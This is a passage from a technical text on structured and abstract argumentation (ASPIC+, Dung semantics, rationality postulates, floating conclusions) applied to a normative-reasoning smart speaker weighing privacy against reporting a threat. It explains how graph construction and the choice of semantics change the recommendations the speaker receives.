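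After step four, the speaker's graph consists of nine numbers and six pairs of numbers. It no longer contains the premises, norms, conclusions, stakeholders, points of attack or failed attacks. Dung's theory does not require this information to compute an extension, but the agent needs it afterwards. The agent cannot act on the result "nodes 7, 8 and 9" without looking up their conclusions.

The program should therefore keep a separate table that links each node to its conclusion, its last norm, its direct sub-arguments and the stakeholders whose norms it uses. It should also keep the triples from step two, including the ones that failed, so that if someone changes the ranking, it can repeat step three without searching for the attacks again.

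The triples also show how many disputes there really are. Prakken (2013), in *Relating ways to instantiate abstract argumentation frameworks*, discusses a malpractice case in which a patient was injured during an appendix operation. Three lines of argument meet:

- Appendix operations are generally not risky, an injury in an operation that is not risky points to negligence, and a negligent doctor owes compensation.
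- A medical test shows that the patient had bad circulation, which makes an operation risky.
- A second test shows that the patient's circulation was fine.

The graph has ten arguments and seven attacks, because every intermediate conclusion is an argument too. A quick sketch would have only three nodes and four arrows, with the second argument in mutual conflict with each of the others. In the full graph, the argument that the operation was risky attacks the argument that it was not risky, and therefore also the arguments for negligence and for compensation, which contain that argument. Similarly, the second test attacks both the claim of bad circulation and the claim of risk that depends on it.

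Three of the seven attacks in the abstract graph repeat others, and the remaining four belong to two disputes, one about the risk and one about the patient's circulation. The graph alone does not show this. If the second test is more reliable than the first, it defeats the claim of bad circulation and the claim of risk along with it, and the doctor owes compensation.

The same pattern provides a check on any finished graph. If X defeats Y, X must also defeat every argument that has Y as a sub-argument. If one of these arrows is missing, step two covered only final conclusions.

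Prakken also proves that the abstract graph is optional in ASPIC+. A program can keep the structured arguments, record only the direct defeats, and accept an argument when it has rejected all the argument's direct defeaters and accepted all its direct sub-arguments. This gives the same result as the abstract graph, and Prakken argues that it is easier to explain. In the structured arguments, for example, the doctor owes compensation because the doctor was negligent, and was negligent because the operation was not risky. An abstract graph cannot show these links because its arrows represent only defeats, but any general-purpose solver for Dung's theory can process it.

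### Other ways to build the graph

**Assumption-based argumentation** allows attacks only on assumptions. In the basic system, as described in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025), rules are certain, each assumption has exactly one contrary, and an argument attacks another by concluding the contrary of an assumption the other relies on. The paper uses ethical principles as the assumptions and recommended actions as the conclusions.

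To express the speaker's norms in this form, an engineer adds a condition to each norm, such as "the reporting norm applies here", and makes that condition an assumption. The engineer then adds a rule that the reporting norm does not apply if the speaker should protect privacy. A2 now attacks the assumption behind A3 instead of A3's conclusion.

With every norm in this form, the same two combinations are acceptable, but the graph grows from nine nodes to twenty: four arguments for facts, five for assumptions, five for the norms' conclusions and six for contraries. *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* (2024) describes ways to shrink such graphs. If the engineer only wants to know which assumptions are accepted, the program can skip every argument that concludes neither an assumption nor a contrary, which leaves eleven arguments in the speaker's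 graph.

The Argument Interchange Format is a common way to store arguments so that different programs can share them. *On Logical Specifications of the Argument Interchange Format*, by Bex, Modgil and colleagues, describes its graphs. Each statement has its own node, and other nodes connect the statements and record an inference, a conflict or a preference. The speaker's five arguments would need nine statement nodes, five inference nodes and six conflict nodes, since a two-way conflict needs two nodes.

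Such a graph keeps everything the abstract one discards, but the format has no method for deciding which arguments to accept. Bex and colleagues therefore translate the graph into ASPIC+, which generates the abstract graph.

**Carneades** is a system inspired by legal reasoning, in which the arguments for and against a statement have to meet a standard of proof. Van Gijzel and Prakken's *Relating Carneades with Abstract Argumentation* also translates it by way of ASPIC+, and proves that the result always has exactly one extension, the same under all of Dung's semantics. This suits a court that needs a verdict, but not Jiminy, which recognises a dilemma by finding more than one extension. Carneades also does not allow loops of arguments, so the engineer could not enter the mutual conflict between A1 and A2 as it stands.

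### Why statements cannot simply be nodes

Skipping these translations and applying Dung's theory directly to a graph with one node per statement can give wrong results. Suppose the speaker's maker argues that the user consented to being recorded because someone ticked a box in the app, which counts as a valid agreement, and a valid agreement counts as consent. Then it turns out that a child ticked the box, which supports a stronger argument that the agreement is not valid.

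In a graph whose nodes are statements, "the agreement is not valid" defeats "the agreement is valid", but no arrow points to "the user consented". Under Dung's theory, "the user consented" is therefore accepted, even though the only reason to believe it, "the agreement is valid", has been defeated.

The natural repair is to add support links and pass defeats along them, so that whatever defeats the agreement also defeats the consent. Prakken lists this rule, called *secondary defeat*, among those proposed for graphs with support links. But suppose the user also signed a paper contract, which counts as consent by itself. The repaired graph still rejects the consent because of what happened in the app, even though the signature is a good reason to accept it.

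Each argument gets its own node, so there are two nodes for consent. The argument about the child defeats the consent argument that relies on the app, but the one that relies on the contract survives.

Wyner, Bench-Capon and Dunne proposed a graph that uses smaller nodes without this mistake. Each rule and each fact is a node, and each condition of a rule has a challenge node. In the example, the challenge "why is the agreement valid?" attacks the rule that leads from a valid agreement to consent. The rule about ticking the box attacks the challenge, and the argument about the child attacks the rule about ticking the box. The challenge succeeds, so it removes the route through the app but doesn't affect the rule about the paper contract.

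Prakken proves that a version of this proposal gives the same results as ASPIC+, but only when an argument's strength depends on its last rule alone and there are no strict rules or uncertain premises. Liao and colleagues' system meets these conditions under its default ranking. It no longer meets them once the Jiminy ranks the stakeholders, because an argument's strength then depends on who supplied each of its norms, not only the last one. Prakken's proof also does not cover the system's one-way contraries and reverse defeats, so someone would have to extend the proof before relying on it for the speaker.

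### How fast the graph grows

A graph of single rules is attractive because a graph of whole arguments can become enormous. Suppose a chain of statements starts from one fact, and each later statement follows from the one before by either of two rules. The first statement after the fact has two arguments. Each rule for the second statement can extend either of these, so the second has four, and the number keeps doubling with each statement. Twenty statements after the fact need forty rules, and the twentieth has 2^20, or 1,048,576, arguments.

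The graph has 2,097,151 nodes, counting those for the fact and every statement along the way. If one argument defeats every argument for the first statement after the fact, it also defeats every argument built on those, so a single declared conflict produces 2,097,150 arrows.

In the speaker's system only constitutive norms can form chains, so the number of arguments can grow too large mainly through long series of legal definitions with alternative tests at each stage. Norms with several conditions multiply the number further. For example, a norm with three conditions and four arguments for each produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arguments.

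General norms are another source of growth. A real rule book would have norms about any user, any visitor and any device, and most programs for ASPIC+ need a separate copy of each rule for every combination of specific people and devices. In a system with a hundred people, a norm about three people needs a million copies. *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (Diller, Gaggl and colleagues, 2025) presents ANGRY, a prototype that uses a database query language to find the copies that could affect the result and leaves out the rest.

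If the rules contain no loops, an engineer can calculate the size of the graph before building it. A fact counts as one argument. For any other statement, the engineer takes each rule that leads to it, multiplies the numbers of arguments for that rule's conditions, and then adds the products. For the chain above, this takes forty short calculations. If there are too many arguments to list, the agent needs a method that computes the accepted conclusions directly from the rules.

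## Checking that the translation gives consistent results

An extension can meet every condition of Dung's theory and still have contradictory conclusions. The conditions concern only the arrows between arguments, so if a conflict has no arrow in the graph, both sides can end up in the same extension. Caminada, in *Rationality Postulates*, gives the example of a budget that covers any two of three products. There may be a good argument for each purchase, and unless the graph represents the limit, the accepted arguments support buying all three. An agent with this fault would accept duties it cannot fulfil together, and would not recognise that it faced a dilemma.

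### The married bachelor

Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, found this fault in several systems, including the original ASPIC. In their example, John wears what looks like a wedding ring and often stays out late with his friends. By one defeasible rule, the ring suggests that he is married, and by another, the late nights suggest that he is a bachelor. Under two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not.

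| Argument | Built from | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | fact | John wears a ring. |
| J2 | fact | John stays out late. |
| J3 | J1 and a defeasible rule | John is married. |
| J4 | J2 and a defeasible rule | John is a bachelor. |
| J5 | J3 and a strict rule | John has a wife. |
| J6 | J4 and a strict rule | John has no wife. |

Nobody has declared that "married" conflicts with "bachelor". In the original ASPIC, J5 and J6 attack each other, and there are no other attacks. The shortcut used earlier on the chain of three arguments starts from the arguments without attackers. Here it accepts J1 to J4 and then stops. The resulting set is the *grounded extension*, and its conclusions include both that John is married and that he is a bachelor.

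ASPIC+ gives an even worse result with these rules. It does not allow attacks on the conclusion of a strict rule, so J5 and J6 do not attack each other either. The graph therefore has no arrows, all six arguments are accepted, and their conclusions include both that John has a wife and that he does not.

### Four tests

Researchers call the tests for such faults *rationality postulates*. Let E be an extension and Conc(E) the set of its arguments' conclusions. The *closure* Cl(S) of a set of statements S is what we get by applying the strict rules to S until they yield nothing new. Sub(A) is the set of A's sub-arguments, and the bar again marks a statement's contraries.

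| Test | In symbols | John in the original ASPIC | John in ASPIC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted arguments have accepted sub-arguments. | If A ∈ E, then Sub(A) ⊆ E | pass | pass |
| Closure: the conclusions include everything that strictly follows from them. | Conc(E) = Cl(Conc(E)) | fail | pass |
| Direct consistency: no conclusion counts against another. | No φ, ψ ∈ Conc(E) with φ ∈ ψ̄ | pass | fail |
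| Indirect consistency: no conflict appears after the strict rules are applied. | No φ, ψ ∈ Cl(Conc(E)) with φ ∈ ψ̄ | fail | fail |

If closure fails, users have to draw some of the conclusions themselves, and they will contradict themselves in doing so if indirect consistency fails. An extension that satisfies closure and direct consistency also satisfies indirect consistency, because applying the strict rules to its conclusions adds nothing new.

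If every extension passes, so does the set of conclusions that all extensions share. But conclusions collected from different extensions can contradict each other. One extension may contain "married" and another "bachelor", so a designer should not merge their conclusions into one list of advice.

The speaker passes all four tests. In both of its extensions, {A3, A4, A5} and {A2, A4} plus the facts, no conclusion conflicts with another. Closure holds trivially because the speaker has no strict rules.

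In its general form, Liao and colleagues' system allows an extension to contain two opposite permissions, so the direct test needs an exception for them. A program that compares only the statements "report" and "not report" will mistake such a pair for a contradiction, so it must also check whether each conclusion is a fact, an obligation or a permission.

### Adding the missing rules

Some earlier systems tried to solve the problem by broadening the definition of an attack. In one, two arguments conflict if strict rules lead from their conclusions to a contradiction. This works for the John example. However, Caminada and Amgoud constructed a case in which four conclusions together contradict a fact although no two of them do, so comparing arguments in pairs misses the conflict.

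Their own solution adds rules. If a married man always has a wife, then a man without a wife is not married. This reversed rule is called a *transposition*. In general, a strict rule has the form

φ1, …, φn → ψ

and for each condition φi it has a transposition that replaces φi with ¬ψ and concludes ¬φi:

φ1, …, φi−1, ¬ψ, φi+1, …, φn → ¬φi

A rule with three conditions therefore has three transpositions. The two-condition rule "if we buy X and Y, we cannot buy Z" has two: "if we buy Z and Y, we cannot buy X" and "if we buy X and Z, we cannot buy Y". Only strict rules have transpositions, so norms still apply in only one direction.

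John's two strict rules have one transposition each, which produce two more arguments:

- **J7** extends J5: John has a wife, so he is not a bachelor.
- **J8** extends J6: John has no wife, so he is not married.

In ASPIC+, J7 now attacks J4 and everything built on it, namely J6 and J8. Similarly, J8 attacks J3, J5 and J7. The grounded extension shrinks to the two facts, J1 and J2. The two larger extensions are {J1, J2, J3, J5, J7}, in which John is married, and {J1, J2, J4, J6, J8}, in which he is a bachelor. All three extensions pass every test.

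Transposition does not guarantee consistency if arguments can attack the conclusions of strict rules, as in the original ASPIC. Caminada shows this with three friends who each want to ride a two-seat tandem. For each friend, there is an argument that they will ride and another that they will not because the other two are on it. In ASPIC+, each of the largest extensions has two friends on the tandem. If arguments can attack strict conclusions, each friend's argument for riding can also attack the argument against it. The three arguments for riding then defend themselves, so one extension has all three friends on the tandem. The grounded extension remains consistent, but larger extensions may be inconsistent.

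ASPIC+'s ban on such attacks has a drawback in conversation. Suppose John says that Bob will attend two conferences, and Mary replies that Bob's budget covers only one trip. "Bob will attend both" follows strictly from two separate claims, one for each conference, so Mary may not attack it directly. She has to argue that Bob will miss one conference in particular, although she does not know which one. Caminada considers this a problem for dialogues between agents but acceptable when one program builds the whole graph, as Jiminy does with its stored norms.

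### What ASPIC+ requires of priorities

In ASPIC+, closure and the acceptance of sub-arguments hold whatever rules and priorities the engineer chooses. But consistency can fail, because priorities can cancel the attack that would prevent two conflicting conclusions from both being accepted.

Suppose the only strict rule in the John example is that a married man is not a bachelor, and the rule about late nights outranks the rule about the ring. The argument that John is married and therefore not a bachelor attacks J4 but is too weak to defeat it. Nothing attacks J3. The extension therefore contains arguments for "married", "bachelor" and "not a bachelor". If we add the transposed rule, that a bachelor is not married, J4 can be extended into an argument against J3 that is strong enough to defeat it, so we conclude that John is a bachelor.

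The consistency guarantee has three conditions. The strict rules must include their transpositions (or satisfy a slightly more general property called contraposition), the axioms must not contradict each other even after the strict rules are applied, and the ranking of arguments must be "reasonable". Prakken explains that a reasonable ranking has these properties:

- Arguments that use only axioms and strict rules outrank all others.
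- Only defeasible rules and ordinary premises affect an argument's strength, so adding a strict step does not change it.
- The ranking has no cycles, and if an argument is weaker than a rival, so is at least one of its largest sub-arguments that end in a defeasible rule or an ordinary premise.

The last property ensures that when an attack fails because the attacker is too weak, the attacker has a part that its rival can outrank. The last-link and weakest-link principles both give reasonable rankings. An engineer who scores whole arguments by hand could easily violate the second property, for example by ranking "John has a wife" above "John is married".

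Caminada sketches why the guarantee holds. Suppose an extension contained arguments for both c and ¬c. At least one of them, say the argument for c, must use a defeasible rule. The transposed rules let us reason backwards from ¬c to an argument against the conclusion of that defeasible rule. The extension must defeat this new argument to defend itself. But the new argument uses only defeasible rules that already occur in the original two arguments, so whatever defeats it also defeats one of them. The extension would then attack itself, which Dung's definition forbids.

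An attack based on a one-way contrary always succeeds, whatever the priorities, as Prakken and Modgil explain in *Clarifying some misconceptions on the ASPIC+ framework*. In the speaker's case, privacy would therefore defeat reporting even if the user ranked reporting higher. Liao and colleagues' reverse defeats also keep the two duties from being accepted together, but they follow the user's ranking.

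### The dispute over ASPIC+

In *Five Weaknesses of ASPIC+*, Amgoud (2012) argued that the framework has a poor notion of contrariness, a very restricted notion of consistency and some counterintuitive assumptions, and that it can give undesirable results. Prakken and Modgil replied to each of her examples.

One example has three premises of the form "x", "if x then y" and "not y", such as "John is married", "if John is married, he has a wife" and "John has no wife". With no inference rules, ASPIC+ accepts all three, because none is the negation of another. Prakken and Modgil reply that a language does not come with a fixed logic, and that indirect consistency depends on the strict rules the user supplies. If the user supplies all the valid inferences of classical propositional logic as strict rules, each of the largest extensions contains only two of the three premises.

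In another example, an argument with three defeasible steps and a final strict step attacks one with three strict steps and a final defeasible step. The second argument cannot attack back, although it seems more certain. The strict rules in this example lack their transpositions. Once these are added, the second argument can be extended to attack the first.

Amgoud also objected to the requirement that strict arguments from certain premises outrank all others, because it means that an argument promoting a more important value can never defeat them. Prakken and Modgil doubt that anyone could give a realistic case where such an argument should win. Their position seems right for an agent's facts, since the importance of privacy is not evidence that a recording was never sent.

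Prakken and Modgil concede that the logic underlying ASPIC+ is not in general "Tarskian", meaning that it does not always meet the conditions that the logician Alfred Tarski set for a consequence relation. For example, a user can write defeasible rules that yield every statement from no premises. They deny that this is a flaw, because some systems that break Tarski's conditions still pass all four tests.

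None of Amgoud's examples refutes the consistency theorem, but they show how much depends on the engineer, since a model with no strict rules can pass every test while containing an obvious contradiction. Prakken and Modgil argue that bad instances do not count against a framework whose purpose is to help people find out which instances are good. This is a fair defence of the theory, but anyone who builds an agent still has to choose an instance and check it.

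Two other criticisms have more force. The first is that using all of classical logic as strict rules lets a conflict spread to unrelated matters. In Caminada's example, one person says that a cup of coffee contains sugar, another says it does not, and a forecaster predicts rain. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the two claims about sugar combine into an argument that it will not rain. The grounded extension then leaves out the forecast. Prakken describes ASPIC*, a variant he developed with Grooters, which avoids this by applying strict rules only to consistent sets of statements and never applying two in a row. A simpler precaution is to enter only the strict rules the domain needs, with their transpositions.

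The other criticism is that the guarantee assumes the program has built every possible argument. D'Agostino and Modgil, in *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic*, point out that agents with limited resources cannot do this. If a program stops before building J7 and J8, John is a married bachelor again. If it builds J8 but not J7, nothing attacks J8, and the grounded extension makes John a bachelor. This result passes all four tests, even though it arises only because the program stopped too soon. D'Agostino and Modgil offer a version of argumentation for classical logic that stays consistent under any priorities when some arguments are missing, as long as the graph contains a certain minimum of arguments. Their result does not cover graphs of norms like the speaker's.

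### When people draw the arrows

Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, accept that abstraction is necessary but warn that modelling examples directly as abstract graphs leads to ad hoc models. The designer has no theory of what the arguments contain or why one attacks another, and so has no general way to tell whether an attack is missing. This warning applies to much of the 2019 Jiminy paper and to the graphs that researchers drew by hand for an autonomous taxi. The ASPIC+ theorem does not guarantee consistent results for such graphs, but the four tests can still be applied if someone writes down what each node means.

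In the smart home example, one extension contains both the parents' argument for alerting only them and the manufacturer's argument for customer privacy. This extension passes the test of indirect consistency if only the parents are customers, but fails if the teenager is also a customer, because telling the parents would then break the duty of privacy. The graph is the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide who counts as a customer before relying on the graph.

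Hand-drawn graphs can also fail the test for sub-arguments. Suppose a designer adds an argument that John's ring is a stage prop and draws an arrow from it to "John is married", but forgets the arrow to "John has a wife". The graph may then lead us to accept that John has a wife while rejecting the only support for it, that he is married.

Adding an arrow between two nodes does not always fix a conflict. If three friends want to ride the tandem and a designer draws arrows in both directions between every pair of them, each extension has one rider and an empty seat. The correct graph needs an extra node for each pair, with an arrow to the third friend. Transposed rules produce these nodes automatically, but a designer working by hand has to remember to add them.

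### A checklist for a finished graph

1. **Label every node.** Write down its conclusion, its sub-arguments, and whether the conclusion is a fact, an obligation or a permission. If two people label a node differently, rewrite it.
2. **List the strict rules.** Include definitions, physical limits and shared budgets, even if nobody used them to build the graph. Add all their transpositions, and check that the facts do not contradict each other under these rules.
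3. **Check the sub-arguments.** Whatever defeats a node must also defeat every node built on it.
4. **Check every pair of conflicting conclusions.** There should be an arrow in at least one direction, unless both conclusions are permissions.
5. **Test each extension.** List its conclusions and apply the strict rules until they yield nothing new. If this adds a conclusion, closure has failed. If two statements on the final list conflict, consistency has failed.
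6. **Look for missing counterarguments.** Use the transposed rules to extend the accepted and rejected arguments alike, and add any new argument that attacks an existing one. Do this even if every extension has passed.
7. **Repeat the checks after each repair and for each ranking the agent may use.** A change in priorities can remove the arrow that kept two conclusions apart.

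## Choosing the semantics

The speaker's graph is consistent, but the agent still needs a semantics, the rule that determines which sets of arguments count as extensions, and the choice changes the advice. With grounded semantics, the speaker receives no obligations. With preferred or stable semantics, it must choose between protecting privacy and reporting the threat while collecting data without permission. CF2, a less common semantics, adds a third option, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat.

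The choice of semantics makes no difference if the graph is finite and has no cycles, meaning that no path of arrows leads from an argument back to itself. Every semantics in this section then gives the same single extension. But two arguments that defeat each other form a cycle, so any graph with an unresolved conflict between obligations has at least one cycle.

### Three labels

Prakken shows that the main semantics can all be defined with the same labels. Each argument gets one of three:

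- **In**, if all its defeaters are out or it has none.
- **Out**, if at least one of its defeaters is in.
- **Undecided**, in every other case.

A *complete extension* is the set of arguments labelled "in" when the labelling of the whole graph follows these rules. Equivalently, it is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.

In the speaker's graph, the four facts and A4 have no defeaters, so they are always in. The other four arguments can be labelled in exactly three ways:

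| A1: comply with the law | A2: protect privacy | A3: report the threat | A5: collect without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| out | in | out | out |
| out | out | in | in |

The speaker therefore has three complete extensions. The other semantics select from these.

**Grounded** semantics selects the complete extension with the fewest arguments, shown in the first row. Choosing it means treating an unresolved conflict as a reason to accept neither side. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension.

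**Preferred** semantics selects the complete extensions that are not contained in any larger complete extension, which are the second and third rows. The second row has one obligation and the third has two, but both qualify because neither contains the other. Using preferred semantics means treating each side of an unresolved conflict as a position worth working out in full. Every graph has at least one preferred extension and may have several.

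**Stable** semantics selects the complete extensions that leave no argument undecided, so every argument outside the extension has a defeater inside it. These are again the second and third rows. Choosing it means assuming that every dispute can be settled one way or the other. This assumption is false for some graphs, which therefore have no stable extension.

An undecided argument can still prevent another from being accepted, as A2 does to A3 in the first row. Prakken calls such arguments "zombie arguments" because they are neither alive nor fully dead.

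### Why the law drops out

A1 is out in both preferred extensions, so the speaker never receives the advice to comply with the law. A1 has two defeaters, A2 and A5. A1 defeats A2 in return, but only A2 defeats A5. A set that defends A1 against A5 would have to include A2, which conflicts with A1, so no admissible set contains A1.

The cause is a one-way contrary that lacks a clear justification. Collecting data without permission counts against complying with the law, but not the reverse. If the engineer adds one entry to the table of contraries to make the conflict run in both directions, A1 also defeats A5, and a third preferred extension appears, containing A1, A3, A4 and the facts. The speaker could then both comply with the law and report the threat.

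A3 also depends on the maker's argument A5. Liao and colleagues first compute the extensions of each stakeholder's own graph, and each graph has only one under all four semantics. The law's extension contains A1, and the maker's contains A4 and A5. The user's contains A2 but not A3, because A2 defeats A3 and nothing in the user's graph defeats A2. When the three graphs are merged, A5 defeats A2, which reinstates A3. The user's duty to report a threat is therefore accepted only together with the maker's duty to collect data without permission.

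### How a dilemma can disappear

Liao and colleagues use preferred semantics for the speaker because it accepts as much as possible. They describe grounded semantics as efficient but warn that it easily leads to empty recommendations.

An empty recommendation can also end the Jiminy's search for a better one. A dilemma is defined as two conflicting obligations in the extensions. The speaker's grounded extension contains no obligations, so there is no dilemma by this definition, and the procedure stops and returns the empty set as its recommendation. With preferred semantics, the same graph does contain a dilemma, so the Jiminy goes on to pool the stakeholders' norms and, if that fails, to rank the stakeholders.

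An engineer who chooses grounded semantics for its speed may therefore disable the later stages without noticing. One remedy is to check the labels too and continue to those stages whenever an obligation is undecided.

### Odd cycles

Suppose Anna says that Ben is unreliable, Ben says that Carl is unreliable, and Carl says that Anna is unreliable. If we trust each person's evidence by default, their arguments form a cycle in which Anna's defeats Ben's, Ben's defeats Carl's, and Carl's defeats Anna's.

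If Anna's argument is in, Ben's is out, so Carl's is in, and then Anna's is out. If Anna's argument is out, the same steps show that it is in. The only labelling that follows the rules leaves all three undecided. The grounded extension and the only preferred extension are therefore empty, and there is no stable extension.

This failure can spread to unrelated arguments. A stable extension must contain or attack every argument in the graph, so adding the three witnesses to the speaker's graph removes both of its stable extensions, even though the witnesses have nothing to do with the speaker's duties. The preferred extensions remain. A program that looks for dilemmas by comparing stable extensions would have nothing to compare and might again report that there is no dilemma.

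A finite graph without odd cycles always has a stable extension, and its stable and preferred extensions are the same. A graph with an odd cycle can still have stable extensions. The speaker's graph has an odd cycle from A1 to A2 to A5 and back to A1, but it keeps its stable extensions because A2 also defeats A1, and A5 also defeats A2.

The shortest odd cycle is an argument that defeats itself. In Prakken's example, a Dutch monk named Hendrik says that he always lies. Dutch monks tend to tell the truth, so we may presume that Hendrik does. But then what he says is true, so he is a liar, and the argument defeats its own step that he tells the truth. If a self-defeating argument is the only defeater of a second argument, and no other argument defeats the self-defeating one, both grounded and preferred semantics leave the second argument undecided.

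### Two further semantics

Some researchers object to letting an argument that nobody can consistently accept block another. **CF2** semantics avoids this by not requiring an extension to defend its members. It first divides the graph into groups of arguments that can all reach one another along the arrows. Starting with the groups that no outside argument defeats, it chooses a conflict-free set that is as large as possible, deletes whatever that set defeats in later groups, and continues with what is left.

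For the three witnesses, CF2 gives three extensions, each of which corresponds to trusting one witness. No CF2 extension contains a self-defeating argument, so such an argument cannot block others. In the speaker's graph, A1, A2 and A5 form one group and conflict pairwise, so each extension contains exactly one of them. Extensions with A1 or A5 also contain A3. This gives the two preferred extensions and a third with A1 and A3.

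The third extension does not defend A1 against A5's attack. That is a serious fault if the engineer had a good reason to make the conflict one-way. If the engineer made it one-way by mistake, CF2 happens to give the same three extensions as the corrected graph.

**Ideal** semantics is a cautious alternative to grounded semantics. The ideal extension is the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. It always includes the grounded extension and sometimes more arguments. For example, suppose X and Y defeat each other and X also defeats itself. Grounded semantics accepts neither, but ideal semantics accepts Y because Y defends itself against X and belongs to the only preferred extension.

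| Semantics | Number of extensions in a finite graph | Accepted in the speaker's graph, besides the facts and A4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | one or more | nothing; or A2; or A3 and A5 |
| Grounded | exactly one | nothing |
| Preferred | one or more | A2; or A3 and A5 |
| Stable | none, one or more | A2; or A3 and A5 |
| Ideal | exactly one | nothing |
| CF2 | one or more | A2; or A3 and A5; or A1 and A3 |

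### Floating conclusions

When there are several extensions, the agent also needs a rule for combining them. Sceptical acceptance requires support from every extension, and credulous acceptance requires support from at least one. But "support from every extension" is ambiguous. It can mean that every extension contains the same argument for a conclusion, or that every extension contains some argument for it. Prakken illustrates this with Brigt Rykkje, who was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, but has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. Dutch people and Norwegians both tend to like ice skating, so each extension supports the conclusion that he likes it, but through a different argument.

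The arguments about his nationality defeat each other, so there are two preferred extensions. Both support the conclusion that he likes ice skating, but through different arguments. We may therefore accept the conclusion if sceptical acceptance requires only the same conclusion in every extension, but not if it requires the same argument. The conclusion is not justified under grounded semantics, because every argument about him is left undecided.

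The same pattern can produce a duty. Suppose one norm classifies a recording as a medical record, another classifies it as private correspondence, and the device must encrypt both kinds of data. Every preferred extension then contains an argument that the device must encrypt the recording, but no single argument for this duty appears in all of them.

Prakken does not choose between the two rules. He prefers to say that a conclusion can be justified in different senses, and that the right sense may depend on the application. One reason to accept the duty is that the agent does not need to know which classification is correct if both lead to the same action. However, both classifications may be wrong, which is a reason for caution. Brigt Rykkje, for example, could be a Swede who was born in Holland and given a Norwegian name. A floating conclusion is therefore safer when the engineer knows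 that one of the alternatives must be true.

Liao and colleagues do not allow reasoning by cases within an argument, but an agent that compares conclusions across extensions does something similar. Their procedure would recommend encryption in this example because, when no obligations conflict, it recommends every obligation that occurs in at least one extension.

### Sceptical about facts, credulous about actions

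A court should be sceptical about whether a defendant is guilty, but a software agent with two conflicting goals may do better to be credulous and achieve one than to achieve neither. In *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, Prakken argues that a single agent can need both attitudes in the same decision.

In his example, a lecturer, John, wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk that day in a remote town, Faraway. He can go by car or by bus, but cannot work in either. He has no reason to prefer one desire to the other, so he can rationally choose either. Then his friend Bob tells him about a train, on which he could work. Another friend, Mary, warns of a railway strike on Friday, but Bob doubts it. John trusts them equally. It does not seem rational for him to choose arbitrarily whom to believe and set off for the station.

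Choosing between beliefs differs from choosing between acts because beliefs can be false. John loses nothing by picking either of two equally good acts, but picking one of two equally well-supported beliefs does not make it true, so he would do better to check with the railway company.

Prakken's method begins by separating factual arguments from practical ones, which contain at least one step to a conclusion about what to do. No factual conclusion may rest on a practical premise, so practical arguments never defeat factual ones. The agent then takes three steps:

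1. Compute the grounded extension of the whole graph.
2. Find every factual argument that the grounded extension does not defeat, and remove whatever those arguments defeat.
3. Compute the preferred extensions of what remains.

Prakken rejects the simpler plan of settling all the facts before deciding what to do, because an agent's goals often determine which facts matter. John, for example, has no reason to think about railway strikes unless he is considering the trip. Anyone who implements the method should use the corrected version of the paper, because the version published in 2006 has a different rule for the second step and the theorem about its proof procedure does not hold.

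*Some Considerations on Epistemic and Practical Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation* (Baroni and Giacomin, 2018) models John's choice of transport as a graph of five arguments. "There will be a strike" and "there will be no strike" defeat each other, and "there will be a strike" also defeats "take the train". "Take the train" defeats "drive" and "take the bus" because John can work on the train. "Drive" and "take the bus" defeat each other.

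Grounded semantics accepts none of the five arguments. Preferred semantics gives three extensions, and in one of them John believes there will be no strike and takes the train. Because the grounded extension is empty, the second step of Prakken's method removes the argument for the train and both arguments about the strike, since those two defeat each other. The third step leaves a free choice between the car and the bus.

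#### A rival method

Baroni and Giacomin compare this with another way to combine the two semantics. It applies grounded semantics to the factual arguments and preferred semantics to the practical ones, but keeps the undecided arguments in the graph. The train is then undecided. It defeats both the car and the bus, so they are undecided too and John gets no advice.

They prove that their method is never less sceptical than Prakken's, since some extension of Prakken's also accepts whatever theirs accepts. They admit that the result for John may seem undesirable, but argue that Prakken's method drops an option that might be strictly better than the other two. If the train is too crowded to work on, all three options are equally good, and both methods leave a choice between the car and the bus.

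Which result is more useful probably depends on whether the agent can wait. If John can still find out about the strike, it makes sense to withhold advice until he does. If he has to leave now, Prakken's method at least gets him to Faraway.

#### Objections

Trevor Bench-Capon objected to Prakken that if the facts behind every option are in dispute, an agent that follows this method cannot rationally do anything. Prakken considers two alternatives. One is to calculate the expected utility of each option, using the probability of a strike. He accepts that this may work when all the numbers are available, but often they are not, and John may still have to reason about the strike to estimate its probability. The other is to show the user every credulously acceptable option and let the user decide. Prakken thinks this may be best in some contexts, but that it blurs the difference between conflicts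 about facts, which call for investigation, and conflicts about actions, which call for a choice.

He recommends his method for settings such as law, where someone must prove the facts of a case but the proven facts may support several legal consequences. He does not claim that it suits every agent.

The speaker's factual arguments are currently W1 to W4 and A4. None of them defeats or is defeated by any argument, so the method's second step removes nothing and both preferred extensions remain.

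The method does matter if the threat is in dispute. Suppose one norm counts the recorded words as a threat, another counts them as dialogue from a television drama, and the only duty in the graph is to report threats. The graph then has two preferred extensions, one with a threat and a duty to report it, and one with a drama and no duty. Liao and colleagues' procedure finds no conflicting obligations, so it recommends reporting. They describe their system as sceptical about institutional facts, but here a disputed fact still leads to a recommendation. Prakken's method removes both classifications and the duty, so the speaker has no duty to report.

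For most duties Prakken's result seems better, since a household should not face the police because of a classification that is no better supported than its opposite. But a sceptical rule takes no account of the stakes, and when many people could die, even a disputed sign of danger may be a good reason to act. The engineer can allow for this by adding a norm whose condition is not in dispute, such as one that says the speaker should ask a person to check the recording if the recorded words match a threat.

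### What people's judgements can show

Another way to choose a semantics would be to find out which one matches human reasoning. Yu and colleagues cite experiments by Cramer and Guillaume in 2018 and 2019 and by Cerutti and colleagues in 2021. They say researchers doing such work often ask whether features that the main semantics share, such as reinstatement, correspond to something real in human thought, and which semantics best predicts how people evaluate arguments.

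The fact that a semantics predicts people's judgements well does not by itself justify using it in a machine. If most people who heard the three witnesses believed Anna, this would support CF2 as a description of their judgements, but it would not make Anna reliable. People also use background knowledge when they read arguments in ordinary language. They may see a conflict as mutual where the experimenter drew one arrow, so their answers would be about a different graph.

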